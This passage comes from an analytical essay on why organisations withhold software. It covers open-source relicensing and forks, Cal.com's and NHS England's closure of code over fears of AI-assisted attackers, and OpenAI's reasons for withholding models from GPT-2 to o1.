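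Counts of Valkey's contributors vary even more by source. Visser counted 49, AWS counted more than 225, and the Linux Foundation's *Valkey* page lists 1,929. The largest number presumably includes people who contributed something other than code for the main program. All three figures may be correct, but comparing a broad count for one project with a narrow count for another can make either project appear to have more contributors.

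Usage is harder to measure than development. AWS reports that tens of thousands of its customers have moved hundreds of thousands of installations to Valkey, though it sells Valkey hosting and benefits from the move. In a JetBrains survey, 53% of developers who use Django, a toolkit for building websites, used Redis as a cache and 7% used Valkey. Both can be true, since Valkey can spread quickly among Amazon's customers while most developers elsewhere stay with Redis.

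OpenSearch has also grown since Amazon gave it away. Downloads rose from 700 million at the handover to 1.4 billion, according to Techzine's *OpenSearch doubles downloads as open source alternative to Elasticsearch*. OpenSearch (2026) put the total at 2 billion in July, with more than 400 contributing organisations. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems download the same program repeatedly. Elasticsearch was still much better known five years after the fork. It scored 114 in early 2026 in the DB-Engines ranking, which estimates popularity from signals such as web searches and job adverts. OpenSearch scored 20, according to a copy of the ranking in *DB Engines Ranking March 2026* (2026).

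There is good evidence that OpenTofu has survived, but little about its market share. heise's *Terraform competitor OpenTofu joins the CNCF in sandbox status* reports that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, accepted it in 2025 into the sandbox, its category for early-stage projects. Five companies had said they wanted to support it with 19 full-time developers for at least five years. By mid-2025 people had downloaded it more than 20 million times, according to Cloud Native Now's *OpenTofu Project Adds OCI Registry to Share and Reuse Components*. Scalr's *How OpenTofu's Community-First Approach is Reshaping Infrastructure as Code* claims 10 million requests a day to the project's registry, where the program finds add-ons. But one automated job can make many requests, and neither number measures how many companies left Terraform.

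Foster's 2026 presentation tried to compare usage of the originals and the forks by counting GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, and the personal copies that developers make on GitHub. By these measures, people use both. The originals lost some users, and lost more where a foundation ran the fork from the start. This evidence is indirect, but it supports the view that the licence changes did the companies some harm.

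### Whether the companies made more money

In August 2024 RedMonk compared the revenue, market value and net income of MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent over time with the dates of their licence changes. Confluent had put parts of its platform under a restrictive licence in December 2018. The companies' revenue kept growing after the changes, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable yet.

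The sample is even smaller than it looks. Confluent changed its licence before it went public, so there are no public results from before the change. MongoDB had been public for only a year when it changed its licence. HashiCorp had only about a year of results afterwards, and IBM's agreed offer also influenced its share price for part of that year. RedMonk acknowledges that other business decisions and the wider market affected the results. It also discloses that three of the four companies were its clients, which might have discouraged it from publishing an unwelcome finding, but it published one.

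A more basic problem is that nobody knows what would have happened under the old licences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's revenue was growing by 40% a year and would have slowed to 25% as cloud providers took its customers. If the new licence kept growth at 40%, it would have been a great success, but RedMonk's chart would show no change. The chart would look the same if the licence had done nothing and growth had stayed at 40% anyway. The comparison is good evidence against a large and obvious boost to revenue, but it can't rule out a useful effect such as preventing a slowdown.

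Restricting access can be profitable, at least by one company's account. Foster and Germonprez describe Buoyant, the company behind Linkerd, a tool that manages traffic between programs. In February 2024 Buoyant stopped giving away ready-to-run packages of its stable releases, though the source code stayed open. That October it announced that the change had let it double its recurring revenue and become profitable. It also said it had spent some of the money on more maintainers and support staff for the open project. Buoyant had a strong incentive to present its decision as a success, but if its account is right, the commercial motive and the promise to fund the project were both real.

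### What the results can show about motive

A fork shows that the new terms hurt some people who had the skill and money to leave, but it shows very little about why the company changed the terms. Amazon would have wanted its own version of Elasticsearch whether Elastic was desperate for money or merely greedy, because the new licence threatened Amazon's service in both cases. The fork was about equally likely under either motive, so it should barely change anyone's opinion about which one Elastic had.

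Losing timely access to a program can be enough to make users fork it, even if its licence doesn't change. The software company Perforce, which owns the server configuration tool Puppet, announced that it would publish Puppet's source code less often. This left the open version several releases behind Perforce's own. The code it did publish kept its open licence, but Foster and Germonprez report that users forked Puppet in January 2025.

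Whether a fork appears also depends on circumstances unrelated to motive. MongoDB, Elastic and Redis all adopted the SSPL, alone or alongside another licence. Elastic's change led to a fork within months and Redis's within days, but Foster notes that MongoDB's led to none. That doesn't show that MongoDB's intentions were purer. Instead of forking MongoDB, Amazon offers DocumentDB, a compatible service, much as a competitor may build its own version of an AI model whose weights it cannot get. MongoDB's earlier licence, the AGPL, may also have discouraged a fork, because the fork would have stayed under it and Amazon would have had to publish its changes. Redis was easier to fork because many people outside the company already knew the code.

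OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey are a poor sample of relicensings, because most led to no lasting fork. The 18 or so that Foster counted had led to only five lasting forks by 2024, all from the decisions of three companies. Elastic's change produced both OpenSearch and a fork of Kibana, and HashiCorp's produced both OpenTofu and a fork of Vault, its program for storing passwords and keys. Anyone who judges relicensing by these famous cases will overestimate how often users can fight back, and may mistake companies whose changes led to no lasting fork for more honest ones.

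The financial results are no better a guide to intentions. A company can try to make more money and fail, so RedMonk's finding doesn't rule out a commercial motive. Higher profits wouldn't have proved that "sustainability" was an excuse either, since an honest company would also have welcomed them.

Critics who use the "rights ratchet" model infer motive from the overall pattern of a company's actions. Meshed Insights' *The Rights Ratchet Model* (2021) adds that companies blame "freeloaders" as they remove users' rights. To its credit, it placed Redis on this path three years before Redis changed its main licence. But the model is hard to prove wrong, because its steps can come in any order and are only ones that companies "may" take. A company that started with good intentions and restricted its licence each time money ran short would show much the same pattern as one that had planned every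 step.

Evidence from before the decision can better distinguish those two explanations. RedMonk reports that relicensing had become so routine that potential investors were asking founders when they would do it, rather than if. A founder who hears that question while the project is still open has a commercial reason to restrict it later, even if no cloud provider misbehaves. RedMonk names no founders or investors, so its report doesn't show that any particular company had this motive. Records of such conversations at Elastic or Redis, dated before their complaints about Amazon, would be far stronger evidence of a plan than the forks are.

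## Cal.com and NHS England: closing code for fear of AI attackers

The licences that Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis adopted kept competitors from selling the companies' software, but anyone could still read the code. In spring 2026 two organisations hid their code altogether, and both said they feared attackers using AI. Cal.com sells software for booking appointments and competes with companies such as Calendly and Doodle, so a commercial motive could explain its decision. NHS England, which runs the National Health Service in England, writes software with public money and has no software business to protect, so a commercial motive is unlikely to explain its decision.

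### Cal.com and Cal.diy

Cal.com closed the code of its production service in April 2026, after five years as an open-source company. Pumfleet, its co-founder, compared openness to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault" and argued that breaking in no longer takes a skilled hacker with a lot of patience. Pumfleet added that the new AI scanning services each found different vulnerabilities, so Cal.com couldn't rely on any one of them to determine whether its code was safe.

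Until then Cal.com had used the AGPL. Mann notes in *Cal.com* that a separate commercial licence covered the enterprise features. Businesses needed a paid subscription to use those features for real work, even on their own servers.

Cal.com left the public a reduced version called Cal.diy, which consists of the parts that were already open source, without the enterprise features. OpenAlternative's directory entry, *Cal.com*, describes it as an edition for people who want to run the program themselves, with calendar syncing, video calls and payments. Businesses that want the enterprise features still have to pay Cal.com. Mann lists prices of $15 a month per user for teams and $37 for larger organisations, with a minimum of 30 users for a paid copy on the customer's own servers.

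Cal.diy's licence is weak evidence that Cal.com's safety reason was genuine. Cal.com chose the MIT licence, which lets competitors improve the code and sell the result without publishing their changes. The AGPL would have prevented that. A company thinking mainly about competitors would have had little reason to choose the more permissive licence. But competitors already had the old AGPL copies, and Cal.diy leaves out the features that businesses pay for, so Cal.com may not have given up much.

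Cal.com also had recent reasons to worry about security. eSecurity Planet's *Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings* quotes the firm Gecko Security, which found that attackers could take over any Cal.com account, including administrators' accounts, and read everyone's booking data. The fault was in access control, the checks on who may see or change what. OSV's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes another flaw that became public in January. An attacker could get full access to someone's account by supplying that person's email address while updating a login session. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and Cal.com fixed it in version 6.0.7.

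Cal.com had just learned that strangers could log in as any of its customers, so it had good reason to take security seriously. Yet Pumfleet mentioned neither flaw in the announcement and cited a vulnerability in a BSD operating system instead. Perhaps Cal.com didn't want to remind customers of its own flaws, although they support its stated reason for closing its code better than the BSD example does.

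Pumfleet gave a fuller explanation in May at Web Summit, a technology conference in Vancouver. apenwarr (2026) published a transcript in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*. Asked whether customers had demanded the change, Pumfleet didn't say that they had, and described "a bit of a risk assessment" and the trouble with AI tools that give inconsistent answers. Pumfleet also raised a new concern about access, as Cal.com wasn't among the organisations Anthropic had allowed to use Claude Mythos Preview. Pumfleet said that something might now exist that could completely break Cal.com's code, and that the company had no good opportunity to defend itself. Pumfleet also feared that a Chinese developer would release an equivalent that anyone could download.

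This is a better argument than the one about blueprints. If attackers might get a powerful tool before Cal.com does, hiding the code could delay them. By the same reasoning, Cal.com could reopen the code once it had tools as good as the attackers' to test it with. Pumfleet didn't offer that condition in April or May. The announcement expressed only a hope of returning to open source "one day".

### NHS England's default of private code

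On 29 April 2026 NHS England sent its staff a guidance note called SDLC-8. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), the note required every code repository (the online folder that holds a project's code and its history) to be private by default from 11 May. Teams had until 6 May to request an exemption, and the Engineering Board would grant one only for an "explicit and exceptional need".

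NHS England told its staff that public repositories "materially increase the risk of unintended disclosure" of code, design decisions and configuration details. It was particularly concerned about AI models that can take in and reason about large amounts of code, and gave Mythos as an example. A spokesperson told Digital Health News that the restriction was temporary while NHS England assessed the effect of these models.

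Before NHS England restricted access to its code, researchers had found that Mythos could expose "pretty severe" vulnerabilities in commonly used software, according to HSJ's *NHSE locks down ‘open source’ code over Mythos AI fears*. One of them, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, runs the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit with early access to the model. He had alerted NHS England to flaws in open-source software that it used, and said they could seriously affect services for the public if somebody exploited them. But he also said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

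Others disagreed about the remedy too. Saif Abed, a health cybersecurity adviser, told Digital Health News that the closure was "a sensible temporary step" and expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan for dealing with it. An open letter of 1 May asked NHS England to keep its code open, and had 74 signatures when Digital Health News reported on it. By mid-May, more than 2,000 people had signed a petition against the closure, according to *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source* (Eden, 2026). Terence Eden was hardly a neutral observer, having led open technology at NHSX, a former NHS technology unit, and helped write the policies that NHS England was abandoning.

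NHS England closed repositories over time, and outside counts of how many differ. *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article for OpenSSF, a group that works on open-source software security, gives a range of nearly 200 to over 850 by 17 May.

### What source code gives an attacker

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) responded to this argument on 14 May without naming NHS England. In *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, GDS (2026) advised departments to keep publishing their code by default. It accepted that source code helps attackers by reducing their uncertainty and speeding up their search, and thought AI might increase this advantage. But publishing code doesn't create the weaknesses, and attackers can also find them by probing the running service, sending it malformed input until something breaks, or studying the ready-made components it relies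 on.

Closing the code therefore mainly delays attackers, which helps only if the defender uses the extra time to find and fix flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 3 days to find a certain flaw with the source code and 30 days without it. Hiding the code protects only organisations that take between 3 and 30 days to find and fix the flaw. One that takes 2 days is safe either way, and one that takes 60 days is exposed either way. If better AI then cuts the attacker's times to 1 day and 5 days, an organisation that takes 10 days loses the protection it had.

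Nobody in this dispute offered a measurement of how much source code helps an attacker. GDS called the advantage modest, citing "user research" but giving no figures. Discourse, a company that makes open-source forum software, argued in *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source* that AI systems don't need source code to find vulnerabilities. A web application already sends much of its code to every visitor's browser, and AI has made that code much easier to inspect. But the checks that decide who may read whose bookings normally run on the company's server, where a visitor can't see them. Gecko's findings in January concerned that kind of check. Someone with the source can look for a missing check by reading the code, while an outsider has to guess where one might be missing and test it.

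Discourse's own method shows how useful source code is for finding flaws. Its AI scanner checks hundreds of controllers, the parts of the program that handle users' requests, for weaknesses. For each suspected flaw, an AI agent writes a test and runs it against a private working copy of Discourse. The company counts the flaw as real only if the test demonstrates it. Attackers can do the same with any open program on their own computers, without sending suspicious requests to the live service. If the code is closed, they have to experiment on the live service, where the operator might notice.

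Discourse used scans of this kind to fix 50 security issues in one monthly release. A full scan of its code would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, or around $50 on a $200-a-month subscription. Discourse cited these figures as a reason to stay open, because defenders can now afford to find their flaws first. The figures equally support Cal.com's fears, because an attacker can buy the same scan at the same price. All 50 issues were in code that anybody could read, and Discourse had been developing in public for 13 years.

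Cal.com's complaint that scanners disagree also has some merit. A defender has to deal with everything that any scanner might find, because an attacker needs only one scanner to find one usable hole. But at Discourse's retail price, a company could run ten different scans for about $20,000 and fix whatever any of them found. Discourse says it spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security scans the year before and got worse results. Cal.com's codebase may cost more or less to scan, but disagreement between scanners is a better reason to use several than to give up on scanning.

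Attackers may, however, need to read the code to find passwords and keys left in it by mistake. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, reports that the security company ControlPlane scanned 349 public-sector codebases and found problems in two-thirds of them. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working Microsoft login credential in public view for 18 months. The credential gave access to all of the organisation's SharePoint sites, which held its shared documents. Lojo (2026), in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*, reports that the same research found more than 100 serious flaws.

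This is the best evidence for NHS England's position, although it came out six months after the decision. NHS England had warned its staff about unintended disclosure, and other public bodies had clearly made that mistake. But hiding a repository doesn't disable a leaked credential. Anyone who copied the credential can keep using it until the owner cancels it, and after that it no longer matters who can read it.

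### Copies already in circulation

Closing a repository doesn't remove the copies other people have made. A friend of Eden archived all of NHS England's repositories, including the ones it then closed. *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) describes a public collection of repositories that British government bodies have withdrawn, along with a list of what was removed. A serious attacker could start there, and the list might suggest where to look first. List found little of interest in the collection, which was mostly website code, statistical scripts and some server software.

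Old copies become less useful to attackers as the live program changes. Cal.com seems better protected in this respect, since Pumfleet wrote that the production code had "significantly diverged" from the version it was releasing and that the company had rewritten core systems such as authentication. If so, an attacker will learn less from an old copy about how customers log in today. But if Cal.com had already rewritten the most sensitive parts before attackers could read them, it may also have needed the closure less urgently than the announcement suggests. Outsiders can't tell, because they can't see when Cal.com did the rewriting or how much of the old code is still running.

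NHS England gave no sign of having rewritten any code before closing its repositories. If a program seldom changes, the archived copy will match the live one for years, so closing the repository only stops people who don't know where to find the copy. The policy therefore protects new code much better than old code. An organisation worried about the future could have developed sensitive new programs in private and left the old repositories open.

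### What defenders lose

Closing code also shuts out people who would report a flaw rather than exploit it. ControlPlane's researcher, Chris Nesbitt-Smith, needed no special access to do the scan. Kobie reports that it used Claude Opus and Sonnet, two of Anthropic's commercial models, on code that 33 public bodies had published. Nobody outside NHS England can now scan its private repositories this way. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for governments to publish their code, makes this objection in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026).

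But an organisation can scan its own private code. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, reported in June that government departments had found and patched hundreds of flaws with help from advanced models. By December an AI trial had found more than 1,300 across 18 departments (iTnews, *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws in government*, 2026). Discourse calls closed source "a reduction in defensive capacity", but the reduction is smaller than it used to be if a $50 scan can do much of what outside volunteers once did. Discourse has paused its own rewards for reported flaws because AI now finds so many that it is hard to decide fairly who should be paid.

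Outside help is most useful to an organisation that can't keep up on its own, and NHS England may be one. In December 2025 it took down its open-source policy pages in what it called a regular clean-up, according to Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025). A source working with the organisation said it had removed them over security concerns and because it didn't think it had the capacity to maintain open-source software. An organisation with too few people to maintain its software gains little from the extra time that closing its code provides.

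Closing the code also stops customers and other users from checking it for flaws. In July 2026, three months after the closure, OSV's *CVE-2026-16624* (2026) recorded a new flaw in the open version of Cal.com. Any logged-in user could have the program send another team's booking data, including attendees' email addresses, to an address of their choice. Anyone running the open version can read the entry and protect themselves, but customers of the closed service have to trust Cal.com to tell them whether it had the same flaw.

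### The threat model that GDS asks for

GDS lets a department keep code closed if it writes a short *threat model*, which must identify the attacker, what publication would add to the attacker's abilities, and how that could realistically lead to harm. The exception must be narrow, time-limited and periodically reapproved. This is close to the marginal-risk method that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for open AI models.

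A department can use the exception only if the system meets a minimum standard, which includes a named owner, a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, automated scanning, no secrets in the code and agreed deadlines for fixing serious flaws. GDS said departments can't close code to make up for missing any of these, and that those unable to maintain a system safely should fix it or retire it.

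Cal.com could probably have written a credible threat model for part of its code. The attacker would be a criminal who wants customers' accounts or the details of their meetings. Published code would let the attacker read the server's access checks and test attacks in private. The attacker could then exploit flaws like those of January, one of which allowed someone to take full control of an account by starting from its owner's email address. That would be a decent case for hiding the login and permissions code for a while, but a much weaker one for hiding the whole product indefinitely. Pumfleet mentioned a risk assessment at Web Summit but didn't describe its findings.

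NHS England's note covered some of the same points. The attacker was, by implication, anyone with a model like Mythos, and publication gave that attacker knowledge of the system's design and configuration. The note was much vaguer about the path to harm, which a rule covering every repository can't really specify because it differs for each. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) lists what had disappeared from public view by November. The list includes code for vaccination and screening services, where a path to harm is easy to imagine, but also interoperability standards, which let different computer systems exchange information, and the code that analysts use to produce health statistics. OpenSSF adds that NHS England published no threat model for the closure.

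Most of these critics favoured openness before the dispute. GDS was defending an existing government policy, FSFE and OpenSSF exist to promote or support open software, and Eden describes being "bitter and angry". Harbuz's organisation also aims to protect open-source technology, but Harbuz had seen the flaws and warned NHS England about them, so Harbuz's objection deserves more weight than the others.

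### Neither had reopened by late 2026

On 23 November, Näder saw no sign that NHS England was returning to open code, and wrote that at least 152 more repositories had disappeared from their public addresses since the beginning of September. Four NHS-related organisations had withdrawn about a third of their repositories since May. Näder works for FSFE, and a missing repository may have moved or become obsolete, so these figures don't prove that NHS England closed every repository for security. But repositories were still disappearing after six months, so the measure doesn't look as temporary as it was meant to be.

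GDS had warned about this in May, writing that closure can become "a one-way door". Once outsiders stop looking at the code, teams grow less careful about what they put in it, and making it fit to publish takes more and more work. OpenSSF points out that GDS sets standards for the whole government but enforces them unevenly, and that NHS England has considerable independence. GDS therefore couldn't easily make NHS England change the policy, even though it could show that the policy was a poor one.

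Cal.com's production code also appears to have stayed closed. In the autumn, Mann still described the company as closed source, with Cal.diy as the open part, and in November OpenAlternative still listed Cal.diy as the community edition.

| | Cal.com | NHS England |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | AI makes public code easier to attack | AI makes public code easier to attack |
| Recent warning | Account-takeover flaws published in January | Researchers with access to Mythos reported flaws |
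| What stayed public | Cal.diy, without the enterprise features | Repositories with an exemption, and others not yet closed |
| Gain apart from security | Protection from competitors | Less code to maintain in public |
| Exit condition | None, only a hope of reopening "one day" | None, only "temporarily" |

### Whether a weak argument points to a hidden motive

Discourse accused Cal.com of using security as "a convenient frame for decisions that are actually about something else". It named three likely pressures. Competitors can read an open company's code and sell a hosted copy for half the price, users of open-source projects argue with the company's decisions, and investors ask why the company is giving away what they paid for. Discourse also said it didn't think Cal.com was acting in bad faith. Both claims can be true if the people at Cal.com had persuaded themselves that security was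 the real reason.

These pressures are real, and the licence changes at Elastic and HashiCorp show how strongly companies respond to the first of them. But they apply to almost every company that sells open-source software, including Discourse. Discourse offered no email, board paper or account from a former employee to show that these pressures led Cal.com to close its code. Discourse also benefits from the accusation, since it sells itself as the open alternative and made the accusation in a post announcing that it would stay open.

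Discourse argues that closing the code was poor security, and infers that security wasn't the real reason. NHS England is a counterexample. It made the same security argument as Cal.com and applied it less carefully, closing standards and statistical code along with everything else, yet it had no competitors to keep out or investors to please.

There is also direct evidence that NHS England meant what it said. It gave the security reason in a note to its own staff, which journalists saw only because someone leaked it, and the spokesperson gave the same reason in public. An organisation with a secret motive has less need to invent a reason for its own engineers than for the press. Harbuz's warning came before the note, and frightened managers might well shut off whatever they easily could. The removal of the policy pages in December, however, suggests that NHS England was losing enthusiasm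 for open source before anyone had warned it about Mythos. But the source who explained the removal gave security as one reason, and the other, a lack of capacity, was not commercial.

One case can't show how often sincere organisations make this mistake, but it suggests that the mistake is fairly ordinary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the organisations that close their code mainly for security would defend the decision this badly, as would three-quarters of those that close it mainly for business. The likelihood ratio is then two-thirds, so someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely would now put the chance that the main motive was security at 40%. That justifies somewhat more suspicion, but it is nowhere near proof of a hidden motive.

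NHS England's sincerity doesn't show that Cal.com was sincere too. Cal.com had the same fear but also stood to gain commercially, and either motive might have been enough by itself. Its decision to close the code doesn't reveal which one mattered, because both could explain it. A source-available licence like HashiCorp's could have stopped competitors from selling the code, but they could still have read it and learned from it, which Discourse says is one of the things companies fear.

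Pumfleet's complaint about Mythos may prove more revealing. If Cal.com closed its code because it couldn't test the code with a model that strong, that reason weakens once it can. Cal.com could still say that attackers' tools had improved too, or that its private code had changed so much that publishing it would take months, but those would be different reasons from the one it gave in 2026.

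## OpenAI's reasons for withholding, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

Cal.com and NHS England closed their code too recently for anyone to test their reasons against later events. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has been explaining since 2019 why it withholds language models or parts of them, so there is a longer record to check. Some of its explanations included predictions, for example that people would misuse a model if they could download it. A company that withheld a model for safety should release it if the danger fails to appear. A commercial motive becomes more likely if the company releases the model only when competitors catch up.

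### GPT-2 and the fear of fake news

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (its weights) and could write coherent paragraphs, though even on familiar topics it produced reasonable text only about half the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the feared uses, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and abusive social media posts. The company published a paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research organisation keeping AI work secret for safety.

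OpenAI knew that some researchers could build and publish an equivalent. It expected the decision only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

It then released the model in four stages.

| 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's view at the time |
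|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A much smaller model for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first, but many others could already build something similar |
| August | 774 million | Minimal evidence of misuse so far, and many helpful uses |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and only slightly more convincing to readers than the August version |

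OpenAI later made the staged release look more planned than it was. In November it wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", but it hadn't mentioned stages in its February announcement. It introduced them in May, when it revised its position, according to MIT Technology Review. Elastic also made its plans look more orderly in hindsight, but OpenAI did announce its next step before taking it. In August OpenAI said it expected to release the full model within a few months unless a research partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version changed its mind. Outsiders could hold OpenAI to that statement, and OpenAI acted in line with it.

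### The replication and the missing misuse

Also in August, a team at Brown University published its own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had replicated many of OpenAI's results. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt the dataset from links that Reddit users had shared. Training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google supplied the computing power. The model scored similarly to GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried.

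The Brown team argued that secrecy works only if a model is hard to copy, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. By August, OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The Brown team reported trying several times to reach GPT-2's creators without success.

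Once the Brown model was public, withholding the original could do little to prevent misuse, because anyone could download a close substitute. OpenAI still waited until November to release it. It said it kept to the schedule, even though others had released larger models since August, to give the AI community a test case of a full staged release. Its stated reason for those last months of delay was therefore mainly to set a precedent, which is neither a commercial motive nor a fear of this particular model.

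*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) bases its finding about misuse of GPT-2 on monitoring of websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It reports that some people there had discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the February announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI's warning had attracted some of the very people the company was worried about.

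The finding has limits. OpenAI couldn't see what well-funded groups such as state agencies were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. It also did most of its monitoring before it released the full version. Its partners had meanwhile shown that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute tuned it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and in one group studied by Cornell researchers, 72% of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. The evidence suggests that few people were misusing the model, but it doesn't show that the fear of misuse was unreasonable.

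### Whether GPT-2 was a publicity stunt

Many researchers thought OpenAI was after attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The researcher Matt Gardner, quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen results from the large model under embargo, while no researcher he knew of had seen the model. His complaint is fair, because a few independent researchers could have checked the claim, and showing them the model would have been no more dangerous than showing it to reporters. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought the company had handled the release badly.

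OpenAI benefited from the attention, and its announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. But a wish for publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the next nine months, when OpenAI negotiated research agreements with four institutions, published a tool for detecting GPT-2's text, and then released the full model publicly. The company had no commercial product until 2020, so it had no sales to protect. It had also predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published.

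Safety was therefore probably the decisive motive in February 2019, though OpenAI probably also welcomed the publicity. A company that wanted to keep a valuable asset could easily have found a reason not to release it in November. The accusation has persisted, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* repeats it when comparing Anthropic's restricted model with GPT-2.

### GPT-3 and the case for hosted access

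OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 it offered access only through an API, an interface that let customers' programs use the model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work; the models were so large that few organisations could run them anyway; and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access.

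The second reason is weak, because a developer can publish weights that few people can run and still offer a hosted version to everyone else. The second reason also weakens the third a little, because most spammers couldn't run a model that only large companies can run.

The third reason did include predictions. OpenAI said it would cut off harmful uses and broaden access over time, and it did both. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people using the model to role-play racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it feared long fake articles, but found in a pilot study that such limits had little effect on violations. By March 2022, OpenAI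 was confident enough in its monitoring to end the waiting list.

This supports the argument for hosting, because OpenAI could adjust its rules when the misuse differed from what it had expected. It couldn't have intervened this way if it had published the weights. But OpenAI hadn't yet published statistics on these incidents, so outsiders couldn't tell how much harm the control had prevented. Spam and racist role-play are also less alarming than the danger OpenAI had first described.

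In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). The deal confirms that the model was valuable, but it is weak evidence of whether safety or money came first. Both a company worried about anonymous abusers and one that simply wanted the money could license a model to a single large, identifiable partner.

OpenAI's commercial and safety reasons each look sufficient, or nearly so, to explain the decision. OpenAI needed income and had listed that reason first, but it had also withheld GPT-2 when no income was at stake. Unlike in 2019, releasing the weights would now cost it income. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights once it became less worried about misuse, but when it became more confident about handling misuse of GPT-3, it admitted more customers and kept the weights.

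### GPT-4 and Sutskever's ranking of the reasons

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld most of the information about how it had built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models without indicating which mattered more.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, was more forthcoming in interviews that week. Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* quotes him saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He also told the business magazine Fortune (Kahn, 2023) that the secrecy was mainly due to competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable.

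This is some of the best evidence of motive in OpenAI's history. If the company had kept these details secret mainly for safety, Sutskever, its chief scientist, would have had good reason to say so, but he told two journalists the opposite. His ranking of the reasons doesn't strictly show that safety concerns alone wouldn't have led to the decision. But he placed the serious danger in the future, so OpenAI would probably have published more in 2023 if it had had no competitors. In terms of the first section's table, business was decisive.

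Vincent also raised a possible legal motive, since a detailed account of the training data could help copyright holders sue. Sutskever answered that training data was technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. Fear of lawsuits could explain why OpenAI withheld details of the data, but is unlikely to explain why it also withheld the model's size and hardware.

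The secrecy also had a safety downside. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people can't judge where a model will fail without knowing what went into it. Sutskever agreed that wider study of the models would be useful, and said OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access to study them.

### What the founders had written in private

OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others. When Vincent asked why the company had changed its approach, Sutskever answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." Yet almost from the beginning he had expected OpenAI to become less open. In January 2016, a few weeks after the launch, he wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to share less as they came closer to building advanced AI. He worried that if they published everything, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could build an unsafe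 system. Until then, he thought, sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk, another co-founder, wrote back to agree.

OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 while defending itself against a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its mission. The company chose which emails to release, so the selection favours it. The exchange is still useful because it dates from years before OpenAI had anything to sell, which means OpenAI can't have invented the safety argument for secrecy to protect GPT-4.

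The email also shows that OpenAI had a self-interested motive for openness, since letting researchers publish helped an unknown laboratory compete with Google to hire them. The private argument concerned AI much more powerful than GPT-4. Sutskever still spoke of that danger as a future one in 2023, so the email and the interviews are consistent. OpenAI sincerely expected to withhold things for safety one day, but by the time of GPT-4 it was already withholding them for competitive reasons.

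### o1 and its hidden reasoning

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out its working in a long *chain of thought* before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a model-generated summary of it. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, its "competitive advantage" and the chance to monitor the chain of thought, among other things.

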